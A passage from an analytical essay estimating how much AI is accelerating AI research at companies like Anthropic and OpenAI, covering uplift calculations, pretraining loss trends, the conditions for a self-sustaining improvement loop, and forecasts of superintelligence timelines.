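| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 1.8x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x | 3x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x | 5x |

The range that METR considers unsurprising, 1.3x to 3x, therefore corresponds to an uplift of anywhere from 2.6x to 25x before the third step.

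That step depends on β, the difficulty exponent. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and AI makes it grow 2.5 times as fast for six months. Efficiency ends up about 2.3 times as high as it would have been without the speedup. With a β of 0.3, the uplift needed to maintain that pace rises from about 6x to 10x, which matches Cotra's estimate. With a β of 0.7, the value implied by the computer-vision data, it rises to about 20x.

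Kwa estimated that a 3.5x uplift would double the speed of research. This figure is lower than Cotra's mostly because it covers research alone, while hers covers overall capability, which also depends on training compute. With Kwa's weights, the threefold speedup in algorithms at the top of Cotra's range would require a 7.4x uplift.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), which suggests a lower uplift. If algorithms normally supply 80% of progress, they need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and the uplift after the second step falls from 9x to about 5x.

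Cotra's calculation starts from the speedup in capability and works out how much AI would have to help researchers to cause it, so it can't confirm that AI did. Anthropic's code output in the third quarter of 2026 implied a similar uplift, roughly 5x to 7x, if the new code was as valuable as the old. That assumption is in doubt.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to score these predictions. The tester shows the model the words "I really like" and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word, "chocolate". The average of this value over many words (strictly, tokens) is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss is better.

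OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most other training methods harness intelligence that already comes from learning to predict text. On this view, pretraining loss is a good way to track progress. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

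*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 takes just under a year at the new rate, compared with almost seven years at the old one. Based on standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, researchers would have expected a slowdown.

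The sevenfold figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable, because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training. The rapid fall in loss since February therefore follows a long period in which pretraining hardly improved. Part of that fall only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached, since GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025.

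The measurements might be misleading. OpenAI says its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in the earlier period, but it would not explain a sharp fall two years later.

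The sample is also entirely code, so loss on it can fall because a company puts more code into its training data, even if the model gets no better at predicting other text. No one knows how to convert a fall in loss into a gain in ability. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

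Despite these problems, the record is useful because it has different weaknesses from the AECI. It comes from another company, doesn't use a benchmark of completed tasks, and measures models before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Neither curve shows whether people or AI found the improvements.

### Reinforcement learning, model size and benchmark tuning

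More reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, could speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. The 2024 acceleration came as companies used more of this training and let models reason for longer. Epoch AI found the acceleration in three of the four measures it studied but not in the fourth, which used unusual machine-learning problems. Models get five attempts and no outside tools on those problems, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Scores may therefore have risen fastest on the kinds of tasks that companies trained for.

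A speedup from scaling up reinforcement learning should be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the length of tasks that AI can complete, attributes the faster growth in that length to this scaling. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of training compute, because companies can then no longer expand it faster than their total compute. If Anthropic was still expanding it that fast during 2026, part of the rise in AECI may not last. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning, so it could test this explanation better than outsiders can. OpenAI's falling loss needs a different explanation, because reinforcement learning comes after the training stage that the loss measures.

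One exceptional model may also have made the trend look faster than it was. Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 13.6 AECI points a year when Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it. In spring 2026, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Mythos Preview was simply a larger model, in which case progress might have returned to its old pace afterward.

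Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, but he argues that Anthropic's newer internal models rule this out because they continued on the steeper path and raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7x to 1.9x. The best evidence against a single jump therefore comes from models that outsiders cannot test. Kaplan's post also weakens the explanation based on size. He writes that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have usually been too high. Mythos Preview could still be an exception.

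Tuning to benchmarks could also inflate the AECI, since Anthropic chooses what to train its models on and which internal scores to keep. But one of METR's two readings of the 1.4x estimate implies that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Evidence beyond benchmarks is limited. In spring, Todd saw Anthropic's fast-growing revenue and rising compute prices as possible signs of faster progress, though he expected the company's revenue growth to slow toward the industry's overall rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI. He also doubted that AI had yet made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration.

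### More chips and more staff

Faster growth in training compute is the easiest explanation for the acceleration to reject. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, compute alone could double the pace of progress only by growing about 60-fold a year. Lorica reports that METR is confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration. Hiring is also an unlikely cause if Cotra is right that human staff is growing at about the usual rate.

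Compute for experiments is a more serious alternative explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. After accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

A simple calculation with Greenblatt's weights, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, gives a similar answer. If experiment compute grew in proportion to labor uplift, labor would account for 55% of the extra research speed on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The growth in compute would also reduce the labor uplift that Cotra's argument requires. To make algorithms improve three times as fast, Anthropic would need three times the labor and three times the experiment compute, instead of nine times the labor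 alone.

The size of the correction depends on how much faster than usual Anthropic's experiment compute grew. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was also indirectly responsible for the chips' contribution to progress. But only the direct effect of AI labor matters for a software-only intelligence explosion, because the stock of chips would be fixed.

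### When AI could have become the main cause

METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic's code output allows a rough check on this. The table uses the simplest version of Kwa's model to estimate labor uplift, then Greenblatt's weights to convert that into research speed. It assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and that experiment compute stays on trend.

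| Period | Code per engineer | Labor uplift | Software progress multiplier | Speedup in capability due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 45x | 6.7x | 2.8x | 1.9x |

These figures tend to overstate AI's contribution because they count every new line of code as equally valuable and ignore the growing difficulty of research. The 45x figure may also include more kinds of code than the earlier ones. Even so, AI explains only a small part of a 1.9x speedup at the end of 2025 and less than half of it in the spring. It could explain nearly all of the speedup by the third quarter, but only if the jump in code output was real and useful.

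The timing at OpenAI also makes AI an unlikely cause of the first improvements. METR dates the change in loss to February 2026, when the median OpenAI researcher used almost no agent labor. The first models after the change also relied on methods OpenAI had chosen before training began. AI may have contributed much more to the models released in the autumn.

If Anthropic's pace has stayed near 1.9x since October 2025, other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could happen if a few large training improvements came first and AI's contribution grew as their effect ran out, but it would be quite a coincidence. The pace may instead have kept rising during the year, in which case 1.9x is an average that understates the current speed. The public data cover only a year and a few frontier models, which is too little to tell which happened.

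## Is the loop now strong enough to sustain itself?

The pace of progress can double without continuing to accelerate. If a new AI tool makes researchers twice as productive and never improves again, progress jumps once and then slows as ideas get harder to find. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster even after a company stopped hiring people and buying chips. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was a little more than half as strong as this requires, though several of their inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer.

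### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The condition r > 1 applies when AI does all the research and research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues drop both assumptions and follow an improvement once round the loop:

return to research × effort response × capability response > 1

The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers. Suppose a company's algorithms become 1% more efficient. The capability response is how much more capable its models become as a result. The effort response is how much the better models add to research effort, which combines people, AI researchers and experiment compute. The return to research, r, is how much extra efficiency the added effort eventually produces. If the loop's strength is 0.5, the original 1% leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total approaches 2%. If the strength is above 1, each round adds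 more than the one before.

The condition follows from the growth equation, with R for research effort:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A 1% rise in efficiency (A) directly changes the speed of improvement by (1 − β)%. It also adds (λ × effort response × capability response)%, because better models do more research. Efficiency's growth rate is the speed of improvement divided by A, so it rises only if the two effects add up to more than 1%. This requires λ × effort response × capability response to exceed β. Dividing both sides by β and substituting r for λ/β gives the condition above.

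### The September estimate

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because they estimate that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They estimate the capability response at 6.5 by comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. At that value, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume doubling efficiency does the same.

They had almost no evidence on the effort response, so they worked out how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

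For a rough estimate of the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a 4x uplift. Spreading that uplift evenly over the 16 points gives

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

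or about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

The 9% is probably too high. The 4x figure is the staff's own estimate, and it is for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. According to Redwood Research's post on the survey, Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question put the figure closer to 1.5x, which would give only 2.5% per point. The 9% is also calculated as if a gain in labor were an equal gain in total research effort, although the researchers still share the same chips. If labor makes up half of research effort, the 9% falls to about 4%.

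But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest ECI points may be worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the effort response is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Later figures and faster algorithms

In November 2026, Cotra cited a 12x uplift from internal models, which allows a later estimate. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, Epoch AI) gives Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI score of 164. Epoch AI does not list Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the record-setting models of early 2025, so that model presumably scored no higher than the existing record of about 143. A 12x uplift over 21 points is about 12% per point, or 6% if labor is half of research effort. The internal models probably score higher than Fable 5.1, which would lower both percentages.

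These figures do not clearly show that the effort response is rising. Anthropic's own index was rising by about 13.6 points a year before the recent acceleration. At 1.9 times that rate, it would have gained about 15 points in the seven months after the 4x survey. Uplift rose from 4x to 12x over that period, which is only about 7% per index point. But neither uplift figure is precise enough to rule out a rise in the effort response.

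Whether the loop sustains itself also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the return to research is ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, below the original estimate of 9%. The table shows the strength of the loop in each case. The loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1.

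| Uplift | Effort gained per ECI point | Strength if efficiency grows 3x a year | Strength if efficiency grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x over 16 points | 2.5% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 4x over 16 points, labor half of effort | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4x over 16 points | 9% | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 12x over 21 points, labor half of effort | 6% | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 12x over 21 points | 12% | 0.76 | 1.6 |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because tenfold efficiency growth is hard to reconcile with a capability response of 6.5. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. With a response of 6.5, that rise implies that effective compute grew only about ninefold a year. Efficiency could then have grown tenfold only if companies had used slightly less training compute each year. If training compute instead grew 4.5-fold a year, the capability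 response would be about 3.7 and the threshold 13%.

If research effort tripled each year while the ECI rose by 14 points, companies added about 8% more effort for each point. Better models would have to supply at least that much to keep progress at the same pace without new people or chips, and more if growth in training compute produced some of the 14 points. The original 9% is therefore enough only if better algorithms account for at least nine tenths of recent progress.

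Research effort may also be growing faster than before, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI made up 5% of research spending and its use kept growing at that rate, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. With efficiency tripling, the threshold would rise from 15% to 21%.

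### An estimate from spending

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the effort response from what companies spend. Their formula is

effort response = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers

γ (gamma) measures how much improving AI researchers is worth compared with running more of them. Older estimates put it between 0.15 and 0.3, so one more ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. Reaching the 15% threshold would then take at least half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and more than all of it if γ is 0.15. If the threshold is 7%, a quarter to a half would be enough. Companies have published almost nothing about this share of research spending, and the estimates of γ combine two studies that used different tasks and models.

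The main estimate leaves out a second loop, in which cheaper copies allow more AI researchers to run, and they could improve both training and running costs. This could push the total above 1 even if the main loop falls short. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is weak at present, because METR's agents ran out of improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun after each spending a few thousand dollars.

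Another problem is that some algorithms only help in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only until they make full use of the available training compute. With a fixed stock of chips, the capability response would then drop to zero, however good the research was. But researchers may have found so many such methods because companies kept building larger models. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

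### How a weak loop can double the pace

A loop with a strength below 1 can still make progress much faster as long as people and chips keep increasing. At a strength of 0.5, every 1% gain from outside the loop eventually becomes 2%. If staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates, the model implies that capability eventually grows faster than before by a factor of

1 / (1 − strength of the loop)

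That is 2x at a strength of 0.5 and 5x at 0.8. A loop with half the required strength would therefore produce about the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. We can't infer the loop's actual strength from that doubling, because the pace takes time to respond and other causes also contributed.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar condition using a "reproduction number" like the one used for epidemics. This number is the gain in research productivity from a more capable AI, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress is weak evidence that it is above 1. A loop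 that has just passed 1 may also look like ordinary progress for some time.

The reproduction number can also exceed 1 for the industry even when it is below 1 at every company. Suppose each of two companies turns a gain of 1 into a further gain of 0.7 for itself and 0.4 for its competitor, through published ideas, shared tools or staff who change jobs. If both start with a gain of 1, each gains 1.1 in the next cycle. An estimate based only on Anthropic's data would miss this effect.

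### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. The argument starts from the estimate that AI already gives Anthropic's researchers an uplift of roughly 10x. Better models should raise that uplift, which would bring still better models sooner.

Compounding makes a large difference even over one year. At a steady 2x, a company makes two years of progress in a year. If the pace instead doubled every four months, the company would spend four months at 2x, four at 4x and four at 8x, and make 4.7 years of progress.

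The extrapolation assumes that METR is right about how much of the speedup comes from AI, that uplift will keep rising faster than research gets harder, and that no shortage of chips, data or human judgment will soon slow progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

Other forecasters reached similar dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures put AI's contribution five months ahead of "AI 2027". All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of such a researcher before 2029 at 50%. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's ratings of its own work that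 AI research there could be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

Most versions of the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues put the loop below the threshold, which gives some reason to doubt that it can sustain itself. Progress could still be fast for a year, because companies will keep adding chips. But if the loop is below the threshold, the speedup would level off unless each new model added more to research than the last.

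Training time also limits how quickly an acceleration can compound. In Burtsev's model, an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, no matter how many researchers a company has. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a three-month cycle, the extra progress would take at least about five months to double.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's conclusions but became less comfortable doing so, partly because of the likely role of experiment compute and partly because METR's evidence covers only the automation of AI research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027, which requires a step beyond automating AI research. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think that developers will struggle to collect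 data on work outside AI research. METR's report contains no evidence on this, so it shouldn't change their minds.

Ege Erdil, who doubted in 2025 that r was above 1, still expects a slower path. In a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

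### Narrow and broad capability

AI that is good at improving AI may not be equally good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which determines how useful AI is in the wider economy. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only narrow capability, so AI could improve faster and faster at designing AI while its effect on medicine, law or management grew at an ordinary pace.

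Faster algorithmic progress accelerates broad capability only if the gain from each doubling of efficiency doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose efficiency doubles twice in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third. If each doubling adds three points to broad capability in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 0.75 in the third, broad capability rises by six points every year. Algorithms improve four times as fast in the third year as in the first, but people outside the AI companies see no acceleration.

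Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress in software, mathematics and parts of chemistry before a broader acceleration. This could happen because computers can check some kinds of work much more easily than others. An AI can measure within minutes whether a program runs faster, and train on the result, but nobody can score a business strategy or a management decision that quickly.

Current models are already stronger in some fields than in others. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall ECI score, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics, but scores lower than Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two had the highest ECI scores. The test covers only one organization's work, but it suggests that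 a rise in the ECI can overstate gains in everyday work.

A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one. While improving its benchmark scores, an AI might discover how to learn from much less data, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help AI with work that produces few clear examples. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects progress on checkable problems to carry over to AI research within a couple of years at most. Patel argues that automated research would then make so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. That forecast depends on the narrow acceleration becoming a broad one, and the measurements from inside Anthropic do not test whether it will.

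### Revenue, chips and data

Better AI also earns companies more money, which they can spend on chips, data and staff. This loop does not require better algorithms, because the revenue can buy more compute to train a more capable model. A 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek gives a general method for adding such loops together, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Progress can sustain itself if the loops' combined strength exceeds 1, even when no single loop is strong enough.

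We can roughly estimate how much these loops could matter. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the ECI has risen by 14 points a year, so each point has come with about 8% more revenue. The estimate assumes that better models caused all of this growth, that compute purchases rise in proportion to revenue, and that labor and compute each make up half of research effort.

| Loop | Strength |
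|---|---|
| Better models improve research | 0.28 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.51 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | 0.26 |
| Total | 1.05 |

The total is just above 1, but software alone provides barely a quarter of the required strength. Some revenue growth comes from more people learning to use existing models. If better models caused only half of the growth, the total would be about 0.66. The calculation also leaves out data, which would strengthen the loops if customers' use of AI produced useful training material.

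These loops are slower than the software loop because companies need time to build chip factories, power plants and data centers. They also face political limits. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies get much of their money from investors, so their spending can rise well before revenue does, but it could also fall quickly if investors lost confidence.

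AI companies' revenue cannot triple every year for long unless the whole economy also grows much faster, and there is little sign of that yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If AI improves by 14 ECI points a year, that is about 0.02% more output per point. The economic loops might therefore sustain an acceleration for a few years, then weaken as AI companies' spending approached the most the economy could support.

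### What companies could publish

In a METR note, two of the September paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper asks AI companies for data that would allow a better estimate.

| Data that companies could release | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including the later stages of training | Growth in efficiency |
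| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms help without larger training runs |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth in human research effort |
| Spending on experiments and on running AI researchers | Contribution of each input |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in total research effort |
| Trials that give researchers more or less capable AI | Effort response |
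| Results of agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | What AI can discover by itself |
| Spending on data, revenue and the cost of raising money | Strength of the economic loops |

Some of this data would be easy to collect. Companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would help show how much a shortage of compute reduces the value of extra labor.

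The trials of more and less capable AI would address the most uncertain part of the condition. They would work best with models several ECI points apart, because the effect of a single point is too small to measure reliably. Suppose a company randomly assigned research teams to two models five points apart and gave every team the same experiment compute. At 15% per point, the teams with the better model should have about 2.2 times the effective research effort of the others. The figure would be 1.5 at 9% per point and 1.2 at 4%. The trial would have to measure improvements in training itself, not code or hours saved.
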